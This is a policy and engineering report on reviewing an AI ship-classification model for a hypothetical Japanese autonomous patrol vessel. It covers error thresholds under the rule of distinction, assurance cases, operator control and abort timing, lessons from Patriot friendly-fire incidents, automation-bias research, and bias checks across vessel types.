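The detailed targeting articles of Additional Protocol I mostly concern harm to civilians on land, but the rule of distinction also binds attackers at sea as customary law. Its legal duties apply to an "attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how language models make military decisions, also starts from this definition.

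A wrong label becomes part of a breach only if the operator relies on it and fires at a civilian ship. So a project can set a limit above zero for wrong labels, although nobody is allowed to plan an attack on a single civilian ship.

The false-warship rate measures how often the model mistakes a civilian ship for a warship, an error that can lead to a breach of the rule of distinction. The opposite error, mistaking a warship for a ferry, endangers Japanese forces but does not break that rule. The project office still needs a separate limit on it, because otherwise a model that classified every ship as civilian would pass with a false-warship rate of zero.

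Before anyone can count errors, a lawyer has to decide what is civilian. A navy's training ship would normally be a warship in law, even though Anneken and colleagues used that class to represent civilian ships. A military hospital ship belongs to a navy, but attackers must spare it, so testers have to treat a "warship" label on it as an error. A merchant ship that carries troops may be a lawful target, although it looks civilian. If engineers sort the test images without legal advice, they will make these decisions themselves, perhaps without noticing.

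Even a correct "warship" label doesn't mean that the ship is a lawful target, because it could belong to a neutral country. The criterion covers only one part of distinction, and the project office should write down who checks the rest.

The law contains no percentage from which to derive the threshold, so the project office has to work backward from harm. Suppose the patrol vessel meets 50 civilian vessels in a month of wartime patrols. If it wrongly proposes 1% of them as targets, it makes one such error every two months. If the operator mistakenly approves one in 50 of these proposals, the patrol vessel attacks a civilian ship about once every 100 months, or a little over eight years.

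Each input changes the interval between wrongful attacks. At a false-warship rate of 5%, it drops to 20 months. With ten such vessels at sea, a wrongful attack would occur about every ten months even at the 1% rate. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how many vessels the ministry intends to buy, which the engineers building the prototype may not know.

The multiplication also assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the model's. They probably aren't, since a ship whose outline misleads the model can also mislead a person looking at the same picture. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on assurance for AI-controlled machines, warns against combining evidence without considering such shared causes. If so, the real interval would be shorter than eight years, and only trials with operators could show by how much.

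All of this is engineering, but whether one wrongful attack in eight years is tolerable is a legal and political judgment. The law sets no acceptable number of wrongful attacks, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. If a better camera could cut the rate to 0.3% at a modest cost, a lawyer could reasonably object that the ministry hasn't done everything feasible, whatever the calculation shows. Even if 1% were the best anyone could achieve, the lawyer might conclude that the vessel shouldn't propose targets in harbors at all.

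The AI specialists can't make this judgment alone, but the lawyers could approve the threshold and the definition of "civilian" during the legal and policy review, when they are already examining the concept.

The 95% confidence level means that a model whose true false-warship rate is above 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing the tests. The figure is a statistical convention, and a lawyer who wanted more certainty could ask for 99%, which would require more testing. The third milestone addresses how many test cases are needed.

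The vessel has to pass in each condition separately because an average can hide a failure. A model with a rate of 0.2% by day, at night and in bad weather, but 3.2% in harbors, would average 0.95% over equal numbers of tests. It would pass on average even though its rate in harbors, where there are the most ferries, is about three times the limit.

The criterion is also easiest to misread for harbors. Suppose 200 civilian vessels and one warship pass the patrol vessel there. At a 1% error rate, it wrongly labels about two civilian vessels as warships. If it also recognizes the real warship, two out of three "warship" labels are false. An operator who has heard that the error rate is 1% may think a "warship" label is 99% certain to be correct. The project office should state how many false labels it expects for every true one in each condition.

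### Setting out the argument

Reviewers have to see how the project office's concept, legal rule, threshold and assumptions depend on one another. Engineers show this with an assurance case, which Kapusta and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. A safety case is an assurance case about safety.

The claims form a hierarchy, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing such cases automatically, explains. Evidence supports the lower claims, and those support the claim at the top. A small case for the patrol vessel could look like this:

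- **Top claim:** Within its four operating conditions, version 1 of the vessel supports attacks on warships without unacceptable risk to civilian vessels.
- **Lower claim:** The false-warship rate is at most 1% in each condition. *Evidence needed:* test results for each condition.
- **Lower claim:** The test images resemble what the vessel will meet. *Evidence needed:* a comparison with recordings from the patrol area.
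- **Lower claim:** Operators catch most of the wrong labels that remain. *Evidence needed:* trials with operators.
- **Lower claim:** The vessel stops proposing targets when it leaves its operating conditions. *Evidence needed:* tests in fog thicker than the limit.

The case will have no evidence at the first milestone, and that is not a flaw. In the process Kapusta and colleagues describe, developers begin by writing down the claims, the kinds of evidence they will need, and how reviewers will accept or reject the result. They can do this from a proposal, before the system exists. Reviewers can then approve the outline and check at later milestones whether the project office has filled it in.

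British defense projects often split a safety case into three parts, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Part 1 contains the requirements, and Part 2 is the argument that the design is safe. If Part 1 leaves out a danger, meeting every requirement won't make the equipment safe.

People tend to give the top claim too little detail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that it name the system and model versions, the operating domain, who has authority over what, and the criteria for acceptable risk. If the patrol vessel's claim omitted the model version, the contractor could retrain the model and keep using test results from the old one.

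For machine learning, the best-known method comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process and argument templates for showing that a trained component is safe enough within a particular system. Its six stages cover, in order, the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A team that follows them produces 34 pieces of documentation.

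*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains a complete safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. The patrol vessel's project office could borrow its structure but not its content, because the vessel may face adversaries who disguise themselves, which pedestrians rarely do.

A well-organized assurance case can still be wrong. Developers often draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows, but using the notation doesn't ensure that the arrows make sense. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out that the analyst is still responsible for the logic and the scope of the evidence. Contractors can now also have a language model draft the whole document. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) found that cases written by a language model link their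 claims in different patterns from cases written by people. That doesn't make them worse, but reviewers should ask the project office to explain the links aloud.

Britain requires much more paperwork than Japan but still has trouble here. Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, reviewed the requirements of the British defense ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI and found eight areas that are difficult in practice, including the adequacy of evidence and argument.

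The Nimrod case suggests a precaution that takes little effort. The project office writes the case for its own system, so it will tend to collect supporting evidence. At the first milestone, reviewers can ask the office which result would make it give up each claim. If the answer for harbors is "a rate above 1%", the office has committed to giving up the claim if the rate is higher than that. If nobody can name a result, the claim is too vague to test.

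### Judgments that resist a number

Meeting the criterion would not make any single attack lawful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI, explains that the duties of humanitarian law apply to each attack, whereas a rate describes hundreds of labels. An operator who can see that a particular ship is a ferry may not attack it on the ground that the model is usually right. Meeting the criterion supports the narrower conclusion that an operator may give the label some weight.

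Some legal judgments, most clearly proportionality, don't lead to a testable criterion. Engineers can estimate how far a missile's fragments fly and test how reliably the vessel detects other boats within that distance. But the operator also has to weigh the expected harm to people on those boats against the military advantage of sinking the target, which depends on the commander's plans that day. A ferry moored beside a warship could rule out an attack one day but not the next, if by then the warship is about to fire on a city.

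Doubt about a person's status is hard to test for a different reason. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. A confidence score can capture only part of that doubt, because it is based only on the image. Having the vessel report "unclear" whenever the model's confidence falls below, say, 90% is a sensible safeguard, and it would have caught the whaling ship. But if a fishing crew is radioing the positions of warships to the enemy, its legal protection may depend on what it is doing and why, which the image doesn't show.

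Surrender is easier to define but harder to test. A warship's crew can surrender by lowering the flag, stopping the engines or taking to the lifeboats, and from that moment nobody is allowed to attack them. Recordings of surrenders are so rare that testers could hardly show a 1% error rate with any confidence. They could stage these signs with their own ships, but a real crew might surrender in a way they hadn't staged.

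Many people conclude that these judgments must stay with a human. One argument is about responsibility. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, governments have affirmed that people must retain decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another is about context. *Responsible by Design* (2025), by GC REAIM, a global commission that the Dutch foreign ministry launched, recommends building in legal compliance from the earliest stage, in a way that supports informed human decisions in each context rather than replacing them.

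Militaries already put numbers on civilian harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes the American "non-combatant casualty value", a threshold for the civilian harm that planners accept in a strike. If a commander may use such a number, it is not obvious why software may not. The best answer is that the threshold doesn't replace weighing civilian harm against the target's military value. People choose it for a particular operation, and an attack below it can still be disproportionate if the target is worth little.

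Another reply is that people judge badly when they are tired or frightened, and the Japanese ministry itself expects some autonomy to reduce human error. A software rule would be consistent, but it could repeat the same error whenever a situation arose that its programmers had not foreseen. A fair comparison has to count the operator's errors as well.

The disagreement depends on why someone wants a human to decide. Tests showing that machines judge better than people should change the minds of those who want a human for better judgment, but not of those who think somebody must answer for every attack, because test results don't make anyone accountable. Japan's ministry requires human accountability as policy, so a reviewer of the patrol vessel doesn't have to resolve the disagreement.

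The project office can leave decisions about proportionality, doubt and surrender to the operator, but the reviewer still has to check what the operator will know when making them. The project office can write testable criteria for that information. The vessel should detect other boats near the target, transmit the picture along with the label, and keep transmitting until the operator can no longer call off the attack. The Straits Times reported that the ministry's Defense AI Vision aims for people to avoid blindly accepting AI recommendations, but an operator who sees only the word "warship" and a button can do little but accept them.

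## Before design approval: operator control and safety mechanisms

At design approval, the Ministry of Defense settles what the contractor will build. Reviewers still see mostly drawings, but this is their last chance to cheaply change the operator's console, the radio link or the way a missile receives an order to abort. Eight of the 17 technical questions depend largely on those choices, and they fall under B-1 (human responsibility), B-2 (operator understanding), B-6 (safety) and B-7 (lawful operation). In its appendix, the ministry suggests tools for B-2 and B-6 but none for B-1 or B-7, so reviewers must decide for themselves what evidence to require for those two.

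### Roles, decision time and approval

B-1 requires that operators can step in at the right moment and know their duties, so the design needs a list of who does what. On the hypothetical patrol vessel, the model finds and labels ships. The operator ashore checks the label, looks for other boats near the target and approves or rejects the attack. The commander sets the patrol area.

"The operator is responsible for every decision to attack" is a weak answer to questions about operator control, because it establishes who is to blame but not whether that person can see enough to decide. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with 35 years' experience of Patriot, the American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, describes where this leads. Weapons like Patriot had to remain under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined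 the term. Developers and users regarded the requirement as met even when it meant little more than having somebody at the console.

Reviewers can more easily check whether operators have enough time to decide. If the design gives the operator 30 seconds, but one operator in ten needs 45 to zoom in, check the ship's transponder signal and ask headquarters, then a tenth of the operators will have to decide before they finish checking. Reviewers should therefore look at the slowest operators, not the average.

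They should also ask why a deadline is short. A warship at 30 knots covers less than a kilometer in a minute, so an operator who is only choosing targets at sea usually has time to decide. If the project office allows ten seconds, it should name the threat that requires that limit.

The design must also specify what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after a person authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The patrol vessel should not attack if its operator does not respond.

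A system that seems to wait for approval can still have a second way to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look at each target after the Tornado was shot down, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. Then radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The missile launched at the false target hit the F-18.

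Patriot's software used rules that people had written, so it was not AI in the guideline's sense, but the same design flaw could occur in any weapon. A diagram with one box marked "human decision" would not have revealed the flaw, so reviewers should ask for a list of every command and combination of modes that can lead to a launch, and check that only a command labeled as approval can cause one.

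The operator's last control is to abort the missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case because he had not done so. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and influenced by hindsight. A missile fired from the patrol vessel at 250 meters per second reaches a ship 10 kilometers away in 40 seconds. If the operator needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake and the link adds a five-second delay, 15 seconds remain to abort. The project office should show this calculation for the shortest range at which the vessel may fire, where there may be no time to abort.

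### Safety mechanisms

The ministry suggests PyOD, a software library that finds unusual data, for the safety mechanism that B-6 calls for. It could help the vessel detect pictures unlike any the developers trained the model on. But this doesn't make the vessel safer unless the design also specifies what the vessel does after detecting one.

| Mechanism | On the patrol vessel | Evidence at design approval | Weak answer |
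|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area and time | Locks the missiles outside the area and hours that the commander has set | A drawing that shows the lock working without the model, and a rule for when satellite navigation fails | "Operators will keep the vessel in its area" |
| Refusal outside the operating conditions | Stops proposing targets when visibility or waves pass the stated limits | A separate sensor for visibility, with the threshold and a test plan | "The model's confidence drops in fog" |
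| Safe state on loss of link | Locks the missiles and steers to a set point | The number of seconds after which the vessel treats the link as lost, and a list of what keeps running | "The link is very reliable" |
| Shutdown | Switches off the targeting model or the missiles while the engine runs | The time each kind of shutdown takes, and a way to do it without the link | "There is a stop button on the console" |

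In each of the weak answers, the safeguard depends on the thing that might fail. A model can give a wrong output with high confidence in fog, and a stop button ashore doesn't work once the radio link is lost.

A safety mechanism can also fail without anyone noticing. Military aircraft carry a device that answers radar queries with a code identifying them as friendly. The Tornado's device had a fault, most likely a power failure, and its crew didn't know, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry. Some power failures apparently triggered no cockpit warning, and the crew could follow the procedure for flying without the device only if they knew it had failed. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended changing the installation so that every kind of failure would trigger the warning.

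The patrol vessel needs the same protection. If its visibility sensor freezes on "clear", the vessel will keep proposing targets in fog. The sensor should send a regular signal that it is working, and the vessel should treat a missing signal as bad weather.

The safe state also needs thought, because no single state is safe against every hazard. A vessel that stops its engine when it loses the link may drift into a shipping lane or be captured. Locking the missiles and continuing to steer looks better, but the collision-avoidance software must then work without help from shore. The guideline does not mention loss of link, so a reviewer who wants an answer has to raise it under B-6.

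### When the mechanisms conflict

Mechanisms that look sensible on their own can still conflict with each other. The hardest case for the patrol vessel is when its link to the operator fails just after the operator has approved an attack.

If the vessel loses its radio link and continues an approved attack, nobody can call it off. The target's crew might surrender or a ferry might come close, and the rule of precaution requires that people be able to react. If the vessel cancels instead, an enemy expecting an attack can save a warship by jamming the radio, which is an ordinary part of war. Because of this military disadvantage, a project office under pressure from the system's future users will be tempted to let the vessel act on approvals given before the link was lost.

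One solution is to make approval expire. The operator approves an attack on one ship, at one place, for a limited time. If the link fails before launch, the vessel cancels the attack. The project office can calculate how the time limit affects the area that must be clear of civilian boats. A ferry at 20 knots travels about 10 meters per second, so it covers 400 meters during a 40-second missile flight and three kilometers during a five-minute approval. Before approving, the operator would have to know that no civilian boat is within that distance plus the reach of the missile's fragments. In a crowded harbor approach, a five-minute approval would almost never be possible.

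Designers can program the missile either to continue or to dive into the sea if it loses contact after launch. Lawyers and commanders should make this choice in writing before engineers build it in, because otherwise a programmer will make it by setting a default.

A safeguard that stops a system outside its operating conditions can conflict with self-defense. In thick fog, the patrol vessel would stop proposing targets just when an enemy boat could approach unseen. Patriot crews faced a similar conflict after the F-18 was lost, when the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval to fire at a ballistic missile, so the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Crews have a reason to switch off a safeguard that leaves them unprotected. It may be better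 to let the patrol vessel's operator engage an attacker manually in fog, using radar without the model's labels.

The standby rule that preceded the F-18 shootdown shows the risk of late fixes. Reviewers should ask the project office to describe, for each pair of safeguards, what happens when both act at once.

### Measures that keep operation lawful

A weak answer to B-7 is "Personnel will operate the vessel in accordance with the law", which would fit a rifle equally well.

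A better design turns the legal limits into settings. The vessel could store a list of ships it must never propose as targets, such as hospital ships, along with the boundaries of the patrol area and the kinds of warship it may propose. The design would specify who can change each setting, and the system would record the picture, the label, the time and the approving person's name for every attack. Because internal rules, such as orders on when forces may fire, change more often than the law does, units need to be able to update these settings without retraining the model.

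Following the rules may not prevent an accident if the rules are too loose. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its self-defense rules, but the British inquiry concluded that those rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. The system's settings for identifying radar-seeking missiles were also too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending toward its base matched them. The inquiry thought the settings should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

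Reviewers can test a B-7 answer by tracing how the system applies one legal rule. For the rule of distinction, the project office would show the function that separates warships from civilian vessels, the setting that limits it, the person who controls the setting, and the record that lets someone check afterward. A lawyer should review all four, since the technical meeting may not include one.

### Why operators accept wrong labels

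All of these controls depend on the operator actually checking, so the most important question under B-2 is whether the design guards against operators relying too much on the system.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Tornado shootdown is a standard example. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed a radar-seeking missile coming at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired after querying the aircraft's identity and getting no reply. According to the inquiry, they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

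The crew also could not check the label against the wider air picture, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, calculated that Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not conditions with few missiles and many friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator control. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counted friendly fire in 18% of Patriot's engagements.

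Operators can also err by rejecting correct output from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people, although its Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the Navy, which trained its crews to put human judgment first, with the Army, which trained Patriot crews to trust the machine. Both approaches ended in a disaster, so telling operators to be suspicious does not solve the problem.

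Experiments can measure how strong automation bias is. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including Japan. Participants saw pictures of aircraft with some features hidden and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In eight of the nine conditions, they then received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Participants in the ninth condition received no advice.

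When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% for people with a middling background and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures include both good and bad changes, so they measure reliance rather than error. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI think they understand it but can't yet see its limits. They did not assign anyone to training, so the result doesn't prove that a short course would make operators worse. Still, a project office that offers a one-day course as its answer to B-2 should show that operators check more carefully afterwards.

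For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

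Training may explain the gap, but the comparison is rough. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. In the practice rounds, the civilians were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while the cadets were right 77% of the time. The civilians therefore had more reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which removes part of this problem.

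Both error rates probably also understate how often people give up a correct answer. The researchers describe counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But their 516 cadet rounds are close to the total expected from counting every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If so, the total includes cadets who were already wrong and had no correct answer to give up. The same problem would affect the finding that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, because some of those people may have been right from the start.

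It's also uncertain how far such experiments apply to professionals. Of the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, and many of the findings of bias came from paid online workers with nothing at stake. But the Patriot crews were trained soldiers doing their own job, so the weaker evidence for experts is not reassuring for the patrol vessel.

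Several design features could make operators more likely to check the model's label. Besides the picture and the label, the console can show the second most likely label, as in "patrol boat 55%, whaling ship 30%". It can also show two measures of uncertainty, a confidence score for how clearly the model favors one label and an outlier score for how far the picture is from anything in the training data. The outlier score matters because a model can be very confident about a ship unlike any in its training data. EQUI(NE2), one of the tools in the ministry's appendix, produces both scores, although the ministry lists it under B-5.

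The console can also hide the label until the operator has judged the picture. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that design features that force people to think for themselves can reduce overreliance on AI. Judging the picture first takes longer, but an operator choosing ships as targets usually has time. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered before they saw the advice, so operators who see the label first may do worse than the cadets did.

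B-2 also covers correcting faults. For this, operators need a way to mark a wrong label and send the picture to the people who maintain the model, who should be required to reply.

Promising to train operators is the weakest answer to B-2. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications but did not substantially lengthen their training, according to Hawley. In fiscal 2010 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still reported that the system's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training.

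### The nine questions of TOAST

For B-2 the ministry also suggests TOAST, the Trust of Automated Systems Test. Operators respond to nine statements, such as "I understand the system's limitations." Four concern how well they understand the system and five how well they think it performs. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) explains that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, developed TOAST because researchers could previously gauge trust only by watching how much people relied on a system. Trials with military-affiliated and civilian groups confirmed the two-part structure, and the scores predicted related attitudes.

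TOAST is quick and inexpensive to run, and a low score is useful to a designer. If operators report that they don't understand the vessel's limits, the console or the manual needs work. But TOAST measures what people think of a system, and B-2 also concerns what they do with it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of trust experiments, found several studies in which people's behavior didn't match what they reported. In *To Trust or to Think*, trust ratings did not correlate significantly with how much people relied on the AI for their overall decision.

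A high score is also ambiguous, because TOAST measures operators' trust but not whether the system deserves it. The Patriot crews of 2003 would probably have scored well. The understanding items have a further weakness, because an operator who has misunderstood the vessel's limits can sincerely agree with "I understand the system's limitations."

Reviewers can learn more from TOAST if they also give operators a short factual quiz, with questions such as "At what visibility does the vessel stop proposing targets?" They can also measure the share of wrong labels that operators reject in a simulator. High trust with a low rejection rate should worry reviewers most.

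### What the operator adds to the error rate

A project office that promises a false-warship rate of at most 1% limits only the model's errors. The risk to civilian vessels also depends on how many of those errors the operator catches. At a 1% rate, the model wrongly proposes ten of every 1,000 civilian vessels as targets. An operator who rejects 90% of these proposals approves one, while an operator who rejects 60% approves four, or one in every 250 civilian vessels.

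The earlier estimate of one wrongful attack in 100 months, at 50 civilian vessels a month, assumed that the operator rejects 98% of wrong proposals. The estimate is very sensitive to that assumption.

| Wrong proposals that the operator rejects | Wrong approvals per 1,000 civilian vessels | Time between wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2 | 100 months |
| 90% | 1 | 20 months |
| 60% | 4 | 5 months |

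If operators catch 60% of the model's errors instead of 90%, four times as many get through, which does as much harm as raising the model's error rate from 1% to 4%. Reviewers would require new tests before letting a contractor quadruple the rate at which the model mistakes other ships for warships, but a smaller screen or a tired night shift could have the same effect without anyone measuring it.

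The West Point result suggests a rejection rate of around 90%, but it would be unwise to use that figure in place of the table. The cadets judged aircraft in seconds, and about half of the advice they received was wrong, whereas the patrol vessel's model will be right most of the time in waters full of warships. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made significantly more errors of this kind with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate model can therefore lead its operator to make more of these errors. Operators used to correct labels on the open sea may keep accepting them in a harbor, where two out of three "warship" labels could be false.

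The project office can start testing before the model exists, using a mock-up of the console, recorded pictures and labels written by the testers, some of them deliberately wrong. The guideline recommends involving future users as early as possible, so the operators in these trials should come from the units that will use the vessel. The engineers who designed the console would be poor substitutes because they already know its weaknesses. The wrong labels should include difficult cases, such as a whaling ship with a harpoon gun. Some sessions should be long and contain very few errors, because operators who expect an error in every picture will look harder than they would on a quiet night.

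The trials must also count correct proposals that the operator rejects. Otherwise an operator who refuses everything would get a perfect score. A criterion for the patrol vessel could be that operators reject at least 90% of wrong proposals and approve at least 90% of correct ones, in each operating condition and within the time the design allows.

If the mock-up trials show 60%, the contractor can either redesign the console or cut the false-warship rate to 0.25%, which would bring wrong approvals back to one per 1,000 civilian vessels. Redesigning the console is probably cheaper at this stage, but the project office will know about this choice only if it tests the operators as well as the model.

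## Before design approval: training data, bias and records

A false-warship rate is an average over many kinds of ship. The hypothetical patrol vessel's model could often mistake one kind of fishing boat for a warship and still meet its 1% limit, if it almost never made that mistake with tankers. Requirement B-3 (fairness) covers such differences, and B-4 (verifiability and transparency) covers the records for tracing their cause.

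Reviewers should look at both before design approval, while the contractor can still cheaply change what data it collects. The US Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* recommends reducing risks from data before any others, because collecting, cleaning and labeling data well is critical to reducing bias.

### What bias means in a weapon

Bias in a weapon usually shows up as different error rates for different groups. A ground robot that watches for armed people could err more often on people in certain clothing, on the old or the young, or on one sex. The patrol vessel could err more often in one region, on one type of boat, or with one sensor, such as its thermal camera. Civilians in the groups with higher error rates then face more risk.

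*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) draws on interviews with five experts and a workshop with 15. It calls a system biased when the system unintentionally favors or disfavors certain people in a way that is "systemic and unfair". This definition excludes deliberate selection, such as a model designed to look for one type of enemy tank.

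This definition concerns people, but it also matters for the patrol vessel's model, which sorts ships, because a boat's size, age and paint depend on its owner's income and home port. A model that misclassifies old wooden boats therefore puts poorer crews at greater risk.

Bias can harm civilians in two ways. The model may mark a fishing boat as a warship, or it may fail to detect a small boat beside a real warship, so that the operator approves an attack without knowing civilians are there. The second error is more likely when the small boat is made of wood or fiberglass, which reflect radar more weakly than steel. A project office will miss this error if it reports only how often the model mistakes other vessels for warships.

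The workshop discussed hypothetical weapons, so it could show how bias leads to harm but not how often.

### How bias gets in

Developers train models on the images they have. SIPRI warns that a model may not detect people in wheelchairs if its training images include none. Japanese recordings would come from wherever Japanese ships have sailed, so they might include many tankers from the main routes and few squid boats. A contractor who filled the gap from the internet would probably find clean daytime photographs.

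Collecting better data can also intrude on people's privacy, because a model that fits a local population needs information about that population. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, point to the risk of more surveillance. The privacy problem is small when the data are pictures of hulls but serious when a robot has to recognize people.

People label what each training image shows. A labeler who has never seen a squid boat may mistake its long racks of lamps for military equipment, and comparing several people's labels won't reveal the mistake if they all make it. SIPRI recommends diverse teams and cultural advisers who know the area of use, so for the patrol vessel, a retired fisherman might be more useful than another engineer.

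**Proxies.** A proxy is an indirect sign that stands in for something developers can't measure. Bruun and Bo give the example of treating prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers may use them widely. Rifles can mislead in the same way, since people also carry them to hunt.

At sea, a missing transponder signal could become such a proxy. International rules require transponders on large ships but not on most small fishing boats. If both the model and the operator's checklist count a missing signal as suspicious, the operator will repeat the model's error instead of catching it.

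A model can also learn to rely on proxies that nobody intended. If most training pictures of warships came from one navy camera and most pictures of civilian ships came from the internet, the model might learn to recognize the camera rather than the type of ship.

Training data that matched the population before a war may no longer match it when the system is used. According to SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict. In the patrol vessel's waters, families might flee in kinds of boats that never appeared in the training pictures.

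### How uneven errors bear on distinction

Humanitarian law does not mention bias, but a biased model makes it harder to apply the rule of distinction to some civilians than to others.

Lawyers disagree about how specific a target description must be. Some experts SIPRI cites think broad profiles, such as groups of armed young men, are hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction, which calls for a judgment about each person or object. Others think the law leaves armed forces wide discretion. In SIPRI's reading, that discretion does not cover criteria that are unreasonable and produce foreseeable, systematic errors.

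For a project office, the main question is which errors it could have foreseen. Once its tests show that the model makes far more errors on squid boats, it can't claim that the next such error was a surprise. An office might be tempted not to sort its results by vessel type so that it never learns this, but that would be a poor defense. A breach of the duty to take precautions doesn't require intent, and SIPRI thinks a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough.

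The ban on "adverse distinction" forbids discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar criteria. It clearly protects prisoners and anyone else a party to the conflict is holding. Whether it also covers the choice of targets is unsettled, so a reviewer who objects to biased targeting should rely on the rules of distinction and precaution instead.

The patrol vessel has one advantage here. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, because recognizing these depends least on judging human behavior. A warship is military by nature, but a merchant ship carrying troops is military only by its use, so a model built to recognize such a ship would have to rely on the kinds of behavior where bias does most harm.

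### Checking fairness on the patrol vessel

One of the two questions in B-3 is whether the project has clarified its fairness requirements for the dataset. "The data will be representative" is a weak answer. A stronger one would be "at least 300 different vessels of every civilian type that regularly sails in the patrol area, in each operating condition, recorded with the camera model that the vessel will carry". The figure of 300 is illustrative, and the right number depends on the statistics of the later tests. The vessels need to be different because a thousand frames of the same trawler count as only one vessel.

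Reviewers can then ask for a count by type and condition. The count could show, for example, that 1,950 of a dataset's 2,000 pictures of squid boats were taken in daytime, although squid boats fish at night.

Reviewers also need to know whether the model's bias stays within an acceptable level. At design approval, they can agree on the table that will show this, and the contractor may have an early model to try it on. Suppose night tests gave these invented results, and assume for simplicity that they are the model's true rates.

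| Civilian vessels | Tested | Wrongly marked as warships | False-warship rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships and tankers | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Ferries and pleasure boats | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Squid boats | 500 | 20 | 4.0% |
| Other fishing boats | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| All | 4,000 | 40 | 1.0% |

The overall error rate is 40 ÷ 4,000 = 1%, which meets the limit, but the rate for squid boats is 20 ÷ 500 = 4%. Squid boats make up an eighth of the vessels but account for half of the errors, and the model proposes them as targets at ten times the rate it proposes cargo ships.

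The overall rate also depends on the mix of vessels in the test. The other three types together have 20 errors in 3,500 vessels, or 0.57%. On a fishing ground where half of the civilian vessels are squid boats, the overall rate would be 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 0.57%, or about 2.3%. The vessel would exceed its limit there even though the model had not changed.

The simplest remedy is to apply the 1% limit to every type of vessel. A rule that only required similar rates would be worse, because a contractor could satisfy it by letting the model err on 4% of tankers too. The list of types needs some care, because the limit won't apply to a type that nobody lists. Testers also have to record the vessel type, region and sensor for every picture, since these details are hard to add years later.

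B-3 also calls for a way to make improvements, so the project office needs a plan for a type that fails. It could:

- collect more night pictures of squid boats and check the labels on the existing ones;
- have the vessel report "unclear" when it sees racks of lamps;
- stop the vessel from proposing targets on squid grounds during the season.

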